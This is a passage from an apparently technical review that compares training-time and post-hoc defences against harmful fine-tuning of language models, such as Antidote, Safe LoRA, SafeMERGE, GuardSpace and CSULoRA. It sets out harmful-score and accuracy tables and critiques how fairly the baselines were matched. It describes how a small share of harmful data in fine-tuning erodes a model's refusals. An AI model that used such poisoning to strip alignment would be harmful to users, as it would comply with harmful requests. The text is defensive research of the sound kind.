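Antidote has the lowest harmful score in every row. Its lead over Lisa ranges from 0.5 points on Mistral to 16.0 on Gemma, and four of the six gaps are larger than chance would usually produce. Antidote is also more accurate than LDIFS in every row, most clearly on GSM8K, where the model learned hardly any mathematics with LDIFS.

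The comparison with Lisa is less one-sided, because Lisa is more accurate in four of the six rows. On GSM8K, Lisa matched the accuracy of plain fine-tuning, while Antidote lost 5.8 points of accuracy but had an HS 7.9 points lower than Lisa's. A stronger drift penalty might have given Lisa the same accuracy and HS as Antidote. Outside these default settings, Lisa or LDIFS sometimes has a lower HS than Antidote, mostly in runs where the method with the lower HS barely learned the task.

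Huang and colleagues summarise Antidote as cutting the harmful score by up to 17.8 points while losing up to 1.83 points of accuracy, but these figures come from different runs on SST-2. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score fell by 17.8 points and accuracy fell by 1.95. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score fell by 14.8 points and accuracy fell by 1.83. Neither figure in the summary is the maximum, since the harmful score fell by 21.5 points on Gemma and accuracy fell by 5.8 points on GSM8K.

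All the harmful scores (HS) are very high, probably because of the starting models. Huang and colleagues aligned base models themselves on 5,000 BeaverTails examples instead of using the vendors' chat models. Llama-2 still had an HS of 52.3 after fine-tuning on film reviews with no harmful data, and 52.8 after training on GSM8K so lightly that it barely learned anything. The aligned model therefore probably gave unsafe answers to about half the prompts before fine-tuning. On that assumption, Antidote undid about 55% of the damage on SST-2 and Lisa about 40%. Even after the repair, the model gave unsafe answers to nearly two prompts in three. These results rank the methods on a weakly aligned model and may not carry over to a well-aligned one.

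### Does Antidote find harmful weights?

Huang and colleagues tested whether Antidote's pruning depends on harmful data. Averaged over four harmful ratios, HS was 67.4 when they used harmful examples to score the weights and 68.5 when they used only benign ones. Plain fine-tuning averages 78.8 at the same ratios in the main results. If that figure also applies to these runs, pruning with benign examples achieved about 90% of the reduction in HS achieved with harmful ones.

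So most of the effect doesn't depend on identifying harmful weights. Removing weights that matter for text in general seems to make harmful answers less likely too, perhaps because it weakens whatever the model learned most recently, or because it makes the answers worse. The accuracy figures give some support to the second explanation. As the pruning share rose from 1% to 25%, HS on SST-2 fell from 73.6 to 57.0, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.1%. (The main SST-2 result matches the run that pruned 10% of the weights, although Huang and colleagues give 20% as the default.)

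Antidote added 0.04 hours to a job in which fine-tuning took 0.78 hours, while LDIFS added 0.41 hours and nearly doubled the memory needed for fine-tuning. A provider can also combine a training-time constraint such as Lisa with a post-hoc repair such as Antidote. Averaged over harmful ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, HS was 68.4 with Lisa, 63.4 with Antidote and 61.2 with Lisa followed by Antidote. The combination was about 0.7 points less accurate than either method alone.

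### SafeMERGE and added safety data

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on benign data and compared SafeMERGE with Safe LoRA, SafeInstr and two versions of RESTA, a repair that adds a safety vector to the finished weights. SafeInstr is the only baseline that acts during training, and it leaves the weight updates unconstrained. The tasks were GSM8K and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the answers to HEx-PHI and to DirectHarm, another set of harmful requests. A second judge gave similar results. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on DirectHarm and then task accuracy:

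| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | SafeInstr | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 7.5 / 26.0 | 10.2 / 26.2 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 5.0 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 72.6 | 12.2 / 71.2 | 10.7 / 71.4 | 8.1 / 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 12.5 / 77.4 | 15.1 / 77.9 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
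| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 11.3 / 74.4 | 23.5 / 78.8 | 11.8 / 78.5 | 16.7 / 78.3 | 9.1 / 79.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 13.7 / 72.7 | 22.3 / 74.4 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 18.2 / 73.6 | 26.0 / 79.6 | 12.5 / 80.0 | 19.5 / 82.8 | 8.5 / 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 12.5 / 77.8 | 19.4 / 78.1 | 10.1 / 78.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 14.2 / 73.2 | 20.2 / 78.8 | 13.1 / 79.2 | 17.1 / 79.1 | 11.1 / 79.5 |

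Models repaired with SafeMERGE give fewer unsafe answers than those repaired with Safe LoRA in all eight rows and are more accurate in six. In the six rows for Llama-3.1 and the Qwen models, the repaired model is also safer than it was before fine-tuning. Removing the damage from fine-tuning couldn't do this alone. The improvement presumably comes from the separate safe adapter, since Djuhera and colleagues measured an unsafe-answer rate as low as 6.8% for Qwen-2 after safety training alone.

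Of the comparisons here, the one with SafeInstr comes closest to isolating the effect of timing. Both methods draw up to 2,500 safety examples from the same collection, but SafeInstr applies them during the customer's fine-tuning and SafeMERGE applies them afterwards. On DirectHarm, SafeMERGE has the lower harmful-response rate in seven rows and ties in the eighth. On HEx-PHI, it is also lower in seven rows and tied in one, though none of those gaps is large enough on its own to rule out chance. SafeMERGE's accuracy is higher in every row, by about a point or less. This is modest evidence for adding the safety training afterwards, at least when the customer's data is benign. However, SafeMERGE had two more settings to adjust, and Djuhera and colleagues chose them using the test prompts.

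The ranking was the same on three sets of telecommunications questions. SafeMERGE had a lower rate of harmful responses on DirectHarm than SafeInstr in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and higher accuracy in eight. For one of those datasets, however, SafeInstr received only ten safety examples, while SafeMERGE's adapter received 1,000.

### IRR with every weight trained

IRR ("identify, remove and recalibrate") cancels weight changes that both oppose the alignment direction and affect weights important for refusals, then adjusts the remaining changes to preserve performance on the task. Wu, Lu and colleagues (*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, 2024) tested it mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning all its weights, and they included no training-time defence in those tests.

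After training on GSM8K, the model gave unsafe answers to 19.9% of harmful prompts and solved 43.1% of the problems. IRR lowered the unsafe share to 0.4% and kept accuracy at 42.9%. RESTA did almost as well, with 0.7% unsafe answers and 41.9% accuracy. Safe LoRA lowered the unsafe share the most, to 0.1%, but also reduced accuracy to 22.6%.

That 22.6% is almost identical to the 22.7% that Djuhera and colleagues measured for the same model before any fine-tuning. Safe LoRA's average safety scores, on both plain requests and jailbreaks, were also within 0.04 points of the original model's. Safe LoRA therefore seems to have undone the fine-tuning completely, as it did when Hsu and colleagues projected every layer. This is uncertain because Wu and colleagues print the same Safe LoRA row in their results for mathematics and for Chinese, including the task score of 22.61. At least one of the two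 rows must be a copying error, and the match with the original model suggests that the mathematics row is correct.

### CSULoRA against SaLoRA and AlignGuard

The CSULoRA experiments include two methods that constrain the adapter during training, SaLoRA and AlignGuard-LoRA. AlignGuard-LoRA penalises drift from the aligned model. The post-hoc baselines include Safe LoRA, RESTA and SPLoRA, which deletes the adapter layers it identifies as likely to harm safety.

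Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small models for three epochs on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones, so p = 0.05. They measured the attack success rate on the 520 AdvBench prompts by searching the answers for refusal phrases. Utility is the average score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows specific constraints in its instructions. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then utility:

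| Method | When it acts | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | – | 2.7 / 73.6 | 2.5 / 76.5 |
| Plain LoRA | – | 60.6 / 83.0 | 48.9 / 84.4 |
| SaLoRA | During training | 40.6 / 81.6 | 54.6 / 85.0 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | During training | 71.5 / 81.8 | 49.2 / 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | After training | 62.1 / 80.9 | 4.0 / 85.1 |
| SPLoRA | After training | 52.3 / 81.2 | 50.2 / 86.8 |
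| RESTA | After training | 5.2 / 66.5 | 6.5 / 63.6 |
| CSULoRA | After training | 1.7 / 79.2 | 1.4 / 85.8 |

CSULoRA brought the attack success rate back almost to the original level on both models, with a difference of five answers on Llama and six on Gemma. Its lead over the training-time constraints was 39 to 70 points, too large for chance to plausibly account for the ranking. The constraints gave little protection here, and AlignGuard-LoRA left Llama less safe than plain LoRA did.

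Methods applied after training did not always work either. With SPLoRA, about half of the attacks still succeeded on both models, and Safe LoRA failed completely on Llama. RESTA restored most refusals but left the models with lower utility than they had before fine-tuning. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also combine safety and utility into one score by multiplying utility by the share of prompts refused. The Llama model before fine-tuning scores higher than every method in the table except CSULoRA.

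CSULoRA gave up some utility on Llama. Fine-tuning raised the IFEval average by 9.4 points, and CSULoRA kept 60% of that gain while SaLoRA kept 85%. This could be the ordinary trade-off from using a smaller adapter, which the comparison can't rule out because it has no run with a uniformly shrunken adapter. CSULoRA, Safe LoRA and SPLoRA all had higher utility than plain LoRA on Gemma, which suggests that the full update was larger than the task needed.

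The safety measure, a search for refusal phrases, is also crude. An answer may contain a refusal phrase and still comply, and an incoherent answer without one counts as a successful attack. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that the search cannot measure how harmful an answer is. They also trained each model with only one random seed. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points or more.

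### The same method in different hands

Safe LoRA appears in nearly all of these papers, and its results vary enormously. Raw scores are hard to compare because the prompts and judges differ. The next table therefore expresses each result relative to the same paper's scores before fine-tuning and after plain training. "Safety restored" is the share of the increase in unsafe answers that Safe LoRA reversed, and "task gain kept" is the share of the improvement in task performance that survived. (The GuardSpace figures for Llama-2 are the ones it shares with AsFT.)

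| Tested by | Model and data | Safety restored | Task gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, summaries, about 9% harmful | 86% | 95% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Gemma, summaries, about 9% harmful | 67% | 80% |
| GuardSpace's designers | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K, 10% harmful | 37% | 98% |
| GuardSpace's designers | Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K, 10% harmful | 78% | 8% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K, benign | 77% | 74% |
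| Djuhera and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K, benign | 42% | 136% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions, 5% harmful | −3% | 78% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, instructions, 5% harmful | 97% | 108% |

The two Qwen-2 rows cover the same model and task, but Safe LoRA restored most of the safety in the first test and eliminated nearly all accuracy in mathematics, while in the second it preserved that accuracy and restored less than half of the safety. This difference would be expected if Safe LoRA projected many layers in the first test and only a few in the second. The training data also differed, since only the first set contained harmful examples, but this alone seems unlikely to have caused the loss of accuracy.

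The effect of the same threshold τ can also vary widely between models. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used 0.5 for both of their models, which worked very well on Gemma but did not improve safety on Llama. Djuhera and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 1.0. The results of a Safe LoRA baseline therefore depend as much on the chosen threshold as on the method.

SaLoRA's results differ just as sharply between papers. When its designers tested it on Llama-3.1-8B at rank 16, it prevented about 85% of the damage that plain LoRA caused. In the CSULoRA experiments by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, it prevented 35% on Llama-3.2-3B and left Gemma slightly less safe than plain LoRA did. The first test used benign data and the second had 5% harmful data, so harmful examples are a plausible cause, as they were for the poor results that GuardSpace's designers got. Another possible cause is that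 Marchenko Breneur and colleagues built SaLoRA's fixed matrix from only 64 safety examples, compared with about 300 in the original work.

SaLoRA's designers reported that it won all eight comparisons with Safe LoRA. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who designed neither method and had no obvious reason to favour either, found SaLoRA safer by 21.5 points on Llama and Safe LoRA safer by 50.6 points on Gemma.

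Lisa had an HS of 5.6 on SST-2 in the AsFT paper and 68.2 in the Antidote paper, probably mainly because the starting models differed. The AsFT test began with Meta's chat model. The Antidote test began with a much less safe model and used five times as many examples, twice the proportion of harmful examples and twice as many epochs. Plain fine-tuning also did more harm in the Antidote test, with an HS of 79.4 compared with 48.0 in the AsFT test.

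SafeInstr's effectiveness depends heavily on the number of safety examples. With ten examples, it left Gemma complying with 90.6% of harmful prompts in tests by Hsu and colleagues. With 2,500, it produced a lower compliance rate than Safe LoRA in seven of the eight DirectHarm comparisons above.

### Who ran the test

Counting each combination of model, task and baseline once, and each adapter rank separately where a paper tests several, the direct comparisons between constraints and repairs come out as follows:

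| Method proposed in the paper | Baselines from the other side | Lower harmfulness | Higher task performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SaLoRA, AsFT or GuardSpace (constraints) | Safe LoRA | 22 of 22 | 12 of 14 |
| Antidote (repair) | Lisa, LDIFS | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| CSULoRA (repair) | SaLoRA, AlignGuard-LoRA | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The proposed method has the lower harmfulness in all 38 comparisons, whichever side it comes from. Knowing who ran the test is enough to predict the safer method, while knowing when each method acts is no help at all. (The totals leave out *Panacea*, which belongs partly to each side.)

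Much of this pattern could be a selection effect, since researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to older ones. The results also contradict one another less than the totals suggest, because Antidote and CSULoRA do not test against AsFT or GuardSpace, and the papers on constraints test no weight-editing repair except Safe LoRA. Both kinds of method mostly beat older or weaker ones, so the best constraints and the best repairs could be equally good.

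The results for task performance are less one-sided and slightly favor the constraints. Constraints did better in 12 of 14 comparisons in the papers that proposed them, and in 6 of 16 even in the papers that proposed repairs. This fits the theoretical argument that a model can compensate for a constraint while it is still learning the task. The evidence is weak, though, because four of those six results are for Lisa, which also trains on safety data, and the other two are for constraints that left Llama complying with 41% and 72% of harmful prompts.

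## Whether the baselines were matched

In the main experiments described so far, the newly proposed method left the model safer in all 38 direct comparisons between a constraint and a repair. Other experiments in the same papers include exceptions, such as Safe LoRA's lower harmful score than AsFT on AGNEWS with 5% and with 15% harmful data. The one-sided main results could come from selective publication or from unequal tests, such as giving the rival method a smaller adapter or not tuning it. A comparison isolates the effect of acting during training rather than after it only if the two methods are otherwise the same, and published comparisons rarely come close to meeting that condition.

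### Baseline rows that match AsFT's

GuardSpace's main table for Llama-2 has seven baseline rows, each with HS and FA on SST-2, AGNEWS and GSM8K. That makes 42 figures, and all 42 equal the ones that Yang and colleagues printed for AsFT. The rows for plain LoRA, Safe LoRA and AsFT appeared earlier. These are the other four, with the same values in both papers:

| Method | SST-2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
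| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lisa, from the base model | 27.60 / 96.90 | 27.20 / 73.50 | 35.20 / 24.00 |
| Lisa, from the aligned model | 5.60 / 93.58 | 16.80 / 81.80 | 16.00 / 19.40 |
| SafeInstr | 9.20 / 93.35 | 16.80 / 84.30 | 17.60 / 19.30 |
| BEA | 7.20 / 91.63 | 16.40 / 84.40 | 38.80 / 21.00 |

So many identical figures suggest that Zhang, Yang and colleagues reused results, but they do not say so. They write that they followed AsFT's setup to keep the comparison fair, and they list each baseline's settings as those "used in our study".

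Reusing published numbers saves a lot of computing, but any difference between the two groups' experiments then becomes part of GuardSpace's apparent advantage. The harmful training data may be one such difference. Both groups call the source "Harmful", but Yang and colleagues cite a paper on adversarial training for it, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite one on unlearning. This may be only a citation error. If it isn't, GuardSpace and its baselines were trained on different harmful examples.

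Zhang, Yang and colleagues also trained GuardSpace without its projector, which allows a partial check of whether the baselines were matched. That model had an HS of 52.0 on GSM8K, compared with 56.0 in the plain LoRA row. If the test had 250 prompts, the difference is ten answers, which is less than one standard error. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have done about as much damage in one group's experiments as in the other's.

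### Adapter size and GuardSpace's ablation

The baselines train rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices, while GuardSpace starts from 128 components. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 1,048,576 trained values instead of 65,536, or 16 times as many. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe the GuardSpace procedure for "each linear layer" but do not state which layers they adapted. If they meant every attention and feed-forward matrix in Llama-2-7B, GuardSpace trained about 320 million values and the baselines 4.2 million. They also give a learning rate and number of epochs for the baselines but not for GuardSpace.

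A larger adapter can fit both the mathematics and the harmful examples better, so the mismatch probably helps GuardSpace on accuracy and makes its low harmful score harder to achieve.

GuardSpace's own ablation is a better control than any of the baseline rows. It varies the starting values and the projector separately, on Llama-2 and GSM8K:

| Starting values | Without the projector | With the projector |
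| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero, as in LoRA | 56.0 / 23.8 | 5.2 / 26.2 |
| Components that matter least on harmful prompts | 52.0 / 28.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 |

The top-left cell repeats the rank-8 LoRA row, so the top row mixes adapter sizes and possibly research groups. The bottom row has neither problem, assuming that Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept the 128 components in both runs. Adding the projector there lowered HS by 48.4 points, from about 130 unsafe answers to 9. The choice of baseline can't explain a drop that large, so the projector works in this setting.

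The bottom row gives less support to the claim about accuracy. With the starting values held fixed, the projector lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, or about three problems. GuardSpace solved 28.0% of the problems and plain LoRA 23.8%, a lead of only about one and a half standard errors, which must come from the starting values, the adapter size or chance.

Adapter size also affects safety. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that HS stayed low with 128 to 512 components and spiked at 1,024. They suggest that the larger set begins to include components that refusals need. But an exact projector would keep the model's outputs on the probe prompts fixed at any size, so the spike must come from harmful prompts that the probe set doesn't cover or from a projector that is only approximate. Either way, the difference between rank 128 for GuardSpace and rank 8 for the baselines affects the comparison,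 and running GuardSpace at rank 8 would remove that difference.

### The failed SaLoRA reproduction

Zhang, Yang and colleagues left SaLoRA out of their tables because their reproduction of it scored below every baseline, but they do not say whether it scored lower on safety, accuracy or both.

Plain LoRA is one of those baselines, so a literal reading is that SaLoRA did worse than no defence at all. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also found SaLoRA slightly less safe than plain LoRA on Gemma, which makes this reading more plausible.

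Too much training is unlikely to explain why SaLoRA failed in the GuardSpace setup. Li and colleagues trained for one epoch on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, or roughly 3,100 steps, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The GuardSpace setup uses 1,000 examples, ten epochs and a batch size of 8, which gives 1,250 steps at a quarter of that learning rate. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, and the result is about ten times smaller for the GuardSpace setup.

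The harmful 10% of the data still seems the most likely cause, although a smaller rank could have contributed if the reproduction used rank 8 like the other baselines. Omitting SaLoRA did not favor GuardSpace, because including SaLoRA's poor results would have made GuardSpace look even better.

### How thoroughly each group tuned the rivals

Safe LoRA's results depend on how many layers it projects, which the developer sets directly or through the threshold τ. Djuhera and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that projecting more layers reduced both harmfulness and task accuracy. They also tuned the other baselines, trying 100 to 2,500 safety examples for SafeInstr and a range of merging weights for RESTA.

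Zhang, Yang and colleagues list a single setting, 40 projected layers, and say it follows earlier work. It does not match the settings in the original Safe LoRA experiments. Hsu and colleagues projected 7 layers of Llama-2 after training on dialogues mixed with harmful examples, about 35% of the layers in Llama-3, and every layer after training on purely harmful data.

Forty layers is also a different dose in each model:

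| Model | Adapter layers (query and value) | Share projected at 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 63% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 56 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84 | 48% |

On Qwen-2, projecting 71% of the layers could well explain why Safe LoRA lost nearly all the mathematics that the model had learned. The Llama-2 result is harder to explain this way, because Safe LoRA kept the accuracy and left an HS of 36.0, even though it supposedly projected almost six times as many layers as Hsu and colleagues needed for a much better repair. But the Llama-2 row probably comes from the AsFT experiments, and Yang and colleagues give no threshold for it, so the figure of 40 projected layers may not apply to that run.

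Yang and colleagues found that AsFT worked with any λ from 0.1 to 10, so they can't have gained much from tuning λ to each task. They also compared AsFT with SafeInstr and BEA at different learning rates, but left out Safe LoRA, the only post-hoc repair among their baselines. Li and colleagues say Safe LoRA is unstable because it depends on its settings, but the main text of their paper doesn't give the setting they used.

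Copying Safe LoRA's threshold τ from another paper doesn't ensure a matched baseline, because the same τ can produce light projection in one setup and heavy projection in another. On Qwen-2, Djuhera and colleagues replaced the base model with a safety-tuned one when computing the alignment direction. Safe LoRA then projected mostly the same layers, but at different values of τ.

Testing Safe LoRA across a range of settings gives a curve of harmfulness against accuracy, of which a fixed setting is only one point. To show that a constraint is better than Safe LoRA, an experimenter has to show that no point on that curve matches it on both measures. Testing one setting can't show this unless the setting is a very good one. Even after a sweep, the experimenter has to choose which setting to report. Djuhera and colleagues kept the safest version of SafeInstr but looked for a balance between safety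 and accuracy with Safe LoRA, which may be part of why they found Safe LoRA more accurate and less safe.

Repair papers have also under-tuned the baselines they compare against. Hsu and colleagues cite a finding that SafeInstr works when safety examples make up 3% of the data. That would be about 1,500 examples for their Alpaca run, but they used ten. Zhang, Yang and colleagues list a rule of one safety example for every ten harmful ones, which also gives ten examples in the default setting. When Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-2 on PubMedQA with SafeInstr, increasing the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,500 reduced the share of DirectHarm prompts that got unsafe answers from 26.0% to 12.2%.

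### Unequal resources

GuardSpace uses 1,040 harmful prompts by default, while Safe LoRA uses none but needs a base checkpoint. Where GuardSpace performs better, the prompts may be part of the reason.

A provider that has those prompts could also use them to improve Safe LoRA. For instance, it could repair the model at several thresholds, test each version on the prompts and keep the best. This takes some extra evaluation but no training.

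SaLoRA's resources would help a post-hoc repair even more, because they include safe replies. SafeMERGE uses this kind of data to train a safe adapter. With 100 examples, Djuhera and colleagues trained a safe version of Llama-2 that gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the DirectHarm prompts, compared with 5.0% for the original model. SafeMERGE with SaLoRA's set of about 300 prompt–reply pairs would therefore be a fairer baseline than Safe LoRA, although it would still need the base checkpoint.

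The same reasoning applies between repairs. SafeMERGE beat Safe LoRA with the help of up to 2,500 safety examples that Safe LoRA never received.

### Overlap between building and testing

SaLoRA's fixed matrix and its test prompts come from separate parts of AdvBench, which may favour it over Safe LoRA.

Li and colleagues' results include a rough control for this. They gave InferAligner, the defence that alters activations while the model is answering, the same 70% of AdvBench used to compute SaLoRA's matrix. If access to those prompts were enough to explain SaLoRA's results, InferAligner should do about as well. It had a lower harmful rate than Safe LoRA in six of the eight combinations of model and rank, but a higher one than SaLoRA in all eight. On Llama-2-7B at rank 16, for example, the rates were 15.7% for Safe LoRA, 13.5% for InferAligner and 3.5% for SaLoRA. Overlap may have helped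 a little, but it doesn't account for SaLoRA's lead.

GuardSpace's starting values come from AdvBench, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues write that they also used AdvBench prompts to check whether the model still refuses after they discard up to 1,024 of the least important components. This would be a worse case of overlap, but the test prompts probably came from HEx-PHI, so the overlap may not exist. The reported attack success rates run from 1.82% to 5.15%, which correspond to 6 and 17 of the 330 prompts in HEx-PHI. No whole number out of the 520 prompts in AdvBench gives either rate.

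GuardSpace's projector matters far more for safety than its starting values. It also worked on HEx-PHI, where the attack success rate stayed near zero with the projector and rose above 20% without it. Overlap is a minor worry for GuardSpace because projectors built from several different prompt collections all gave low harmful scores.

SafeMERGE has a related problem, because Djuhera and colleagues used the test prompts to choose its settings and its safe adapter. They chose the SafeInstr version in a similar way, so the bias favours both methods.

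### AsFT and Safe LoRA, the closest pair

The comparison of AsFT with Safe LoRA is the closest to a matched pair among those between a constraint and a repair. One group ran both methods with rank-8 adapters and the same models, data and judges. Both methods need only the base checkpoint, and both start from the alignment direction and, nominally, the same projector Π.

They differ in how they use it. AsFT applies a soft penalty throughout training, whereas Safe LoRA projects some layers fully and leaves the others alone. To see why this matters, take a single direction outside the alignment subspace. Suppose the task loss there has curvature h and its minimum at w*. With AsFT's penalty, training minimises

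½h(w − w*)² + λw²,

and the minimum is at w = w* · h/(h + 2λ). With λ = 1, the model keeps 80% of the movement if h = 8 and 20% if h = 0.5. AsFT therefore preserves the changes that the fine-tuning data rewards most strongly. These may include changes that the harmful examples reward. A true projection would remove the whole movement in a selected layer and none of it elsewhere, whatever the value of h.

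Yang and colleagues attribute Safe LoRA's weaker results to the fact that it projects only some layers, which they argue disrupts features that the layers learned together. This argument applies only to repairs that select layers, and a post-hoc repair could project all of them.

One can construct a repair that is much closer to AsFT. Take the finished update ΔW and look for the nearby update ΔW′ that minimises

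‖ΔW′ − ΔW‖² + λ‖(I − Π)ΔW′‖².

The solution is

ΔW′ = ΠΔW + (I − Π)ΔW/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, this repair halves the part of the update outside the subspace in every layer, with no threshold. An experimenter could tune λ separately for AsFT and for the repair until both reach the same accuracy, then compare their harmful scores. Both should use the same computed matrix for Π, given the doubts about what the exact formula does. If AsFT's penalty covers almost the whole update, the repair amounts to multiplying the adapter by 1/(1 + λ), and the test compares weight decay during training with shrinking the adapter afterward.

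### Applying GuardSpace's projector after training

GuardSpace offers an even cleaner test, because its projector is hard and fixed in advance. Write B₀A₀ for the starting adapter. After training with the projector P, the layer's weights are

W + (BA − B₀A₀)P.

The ablation without the projector ends at W + (BA − B₀A₀), with different values of B and A because nothing constrained them. The missing control would multiply that model's change, BA − B₀A₀, by P. The whole change has to be projected because the frozen weights are W − B₀A₀, so projecting BA alone would leave B₀A₀ missing from the model's response to harmful prompts.

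This control would share GuardSpace's model, data, starting values, adapter size and probe prompts, and differ only in timing. The ablation has already produced the freely trained adapter, so the control would need only one matrix multiplication per adapted layer and another round of tests.

Both versions leave the model's response to the probe prompts unchanged, for the reasons given in the discussion of timing, so they can differ only on the task and on other prompts. If the control also scored about 3.6 on HS and 28.0 on accuracy, the projector would explain the result, and applying it during training would add little. If the control's accuracy fell towards the original model's 13.8%, that would be good evidence for constraining the update during training. A third version could project the finished update and then train briefly with P in place, to test whether a repaired model can match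 one constrained throughout training.

The test would need more data than the published experiments seem to have used. With 250 prompts, the HS gap would have to exceed about 3.3 points to be distinguishable from chance, and with 500 problems, the accuracy gap would have to exceed about 5.6 points. Using all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set would lower the accuracy threshold to 3.4 points.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not run this control. The Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and AsFT papers came out before GuardSpace, and SafeMERGE's baselines do not include GuardSpace.

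SaLoRA would allow a similar test. The developer saves a finished SaLoRA adapter by multiplying the fixed matrix S into B. Applying the same multiplication to an ordinary LoRA adapter would turn SaLoRA into a post-hoc repair, but Li and colleagues' published safety table doesn't include this case.

The table below lists what each comparison held equal, with the missing control in the last row:

| Comparison | Same group ran both | Adapter size | Tuning | Extra resources | Protected directions |
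| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SaLoRA and Safe LoRA | Yes | Equal (16 and 32) | Safe LoRA's threshold not given in the main text | Different | Different |
| AsFT and Safe LoRA | Yes | Equal (8) | λ varied; Safe LoRA's threshold not given | Equal | Same formula; soft penalty against projection of selected layers |
| GuardSpace and Safe LoRA, on Llama-2 | Apparently not | 128 against 8 | Safe LoRA listed at 40 layers | Different | Different |
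| GuardSpace with and without its projector | Yes | Apparently equal (128) | No sign of separate tuning | Projector prompts on one side only | None without the projector |
| Safe LoRA and SafeInstr, by Hsu and colleagues | Yes | Equal (8) | Safe LoRA adjusted to model and data; SafeInstr fixed at ten examples | Different | None for SafeInstr |
| SafeMERGE and SafeInstr | Yes | Equal (8) | Both tuned | Same safety collection; SafeMERGE also needs a base checkpoint | None for SafeInstr |
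| GuardSpace's projector during and after training | Not run in the GuardSpace paper | Would be equal | Would be equal | Would be equal | Would be equal |

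## What happens as the share and kind of harmful data change

Most of the comparisons so far used a single harmful ratio, p. A provider rarely knows p in advance, and a defence that works when 5% of the examples are harmful could fail at 20%. Two papers compare Safe LoRA with a training-time constraint at different values of p. Yang and colleagues tested AsFT on AGNEWS, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested GuardSpace on GSM8K. Both papers used Llama-2-7B-Chat and kept p at or below 20%.

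### AGNEWS

Each cell gives HS and then FA:

| Method | Clean | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.20 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain LoRA | 2.4 / 82.9 | 16.4 / 81.0 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 24.4 / 84.3 | 46.8 / 83.8 | 21.5 / 83.3 |
| SafeInstr | 1.6 / 83.9 | 15.6 / 81.9 | 16.8 / 84.3 | 25.6 / 85.4 | 21.2 / 83.8 | 16.2 / 83.9 |
| Lisa, from the aligned model | 2.4 / 82.4 | 12.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 81.8 | 20.4 / 82.0 | 20.0 / 76.6 | 14.5 / 79.9 |
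| Safe LoRA | 2.4 / 82.9 | 1.6 / 78.6 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.2 / 82.2 | 20.0 / 80.0 | 6.8 / 81.0 |
| AsFT | 1.6 / 83.0 | 2.0 / 84.3 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 6.8 / 84.5 | 6.0 / 82.8 | 4.1 / 83.8 |

Yang and colleagues point to AsFT's lower average HS, 4.08 against 6.76, as evidence that it is robust to the harmful ratio. But that lead comes entirely from the last ratio. Without p = 0.20, Safe LoRA averages 3.45 and AsFT 3.60. If the test had 250 prompts, Safe LoRA gave 50 unsafe answers at p = 0.20 and AsFT gave 15, while at the other ratios they were never more than about seven answers apart. (Safe LoRA's 4.2 isn't a whole number of answers out of 250, so it may be a misprint.)

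AsFT's accuracy lead is steadier. It averages 2.8 points with or without the last ratio and is between 2.3 and 5.7 points at every ratio above zero. So with up to 15% harmful data, AsFT was about as safe as Safe LoRA on this task and kept more accuracy.

Plain fine-tuning also did more damage at p = 0.20, where its HS nearly doubled from 24.4 to 46.8. Safe LoRA reversed about 92% of the increase over the untouched model's HS of 2.4 at p = 0.15, but only 60% at p = 0.20. Projecting more layers might have made the repair at p = 0.20 as complete, but Yang and colleagues report only one Safe LoRA result for each ratio.

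### GSM8K

| Method | Clean | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.20 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain LoRA | 8.8 / 24.6 | 40.8 / 27.2 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 34.0 / 22.4 | 60.0 / 24.6 | 39.9 / 24.5 |
| SafeInstr | 5.2 / 20.5 | 13.2 / 22.4 | 17.6 / 19.3 | 37.2 / 22.1 | 43.6 / 20.5 | 23.4 / 21.0 |
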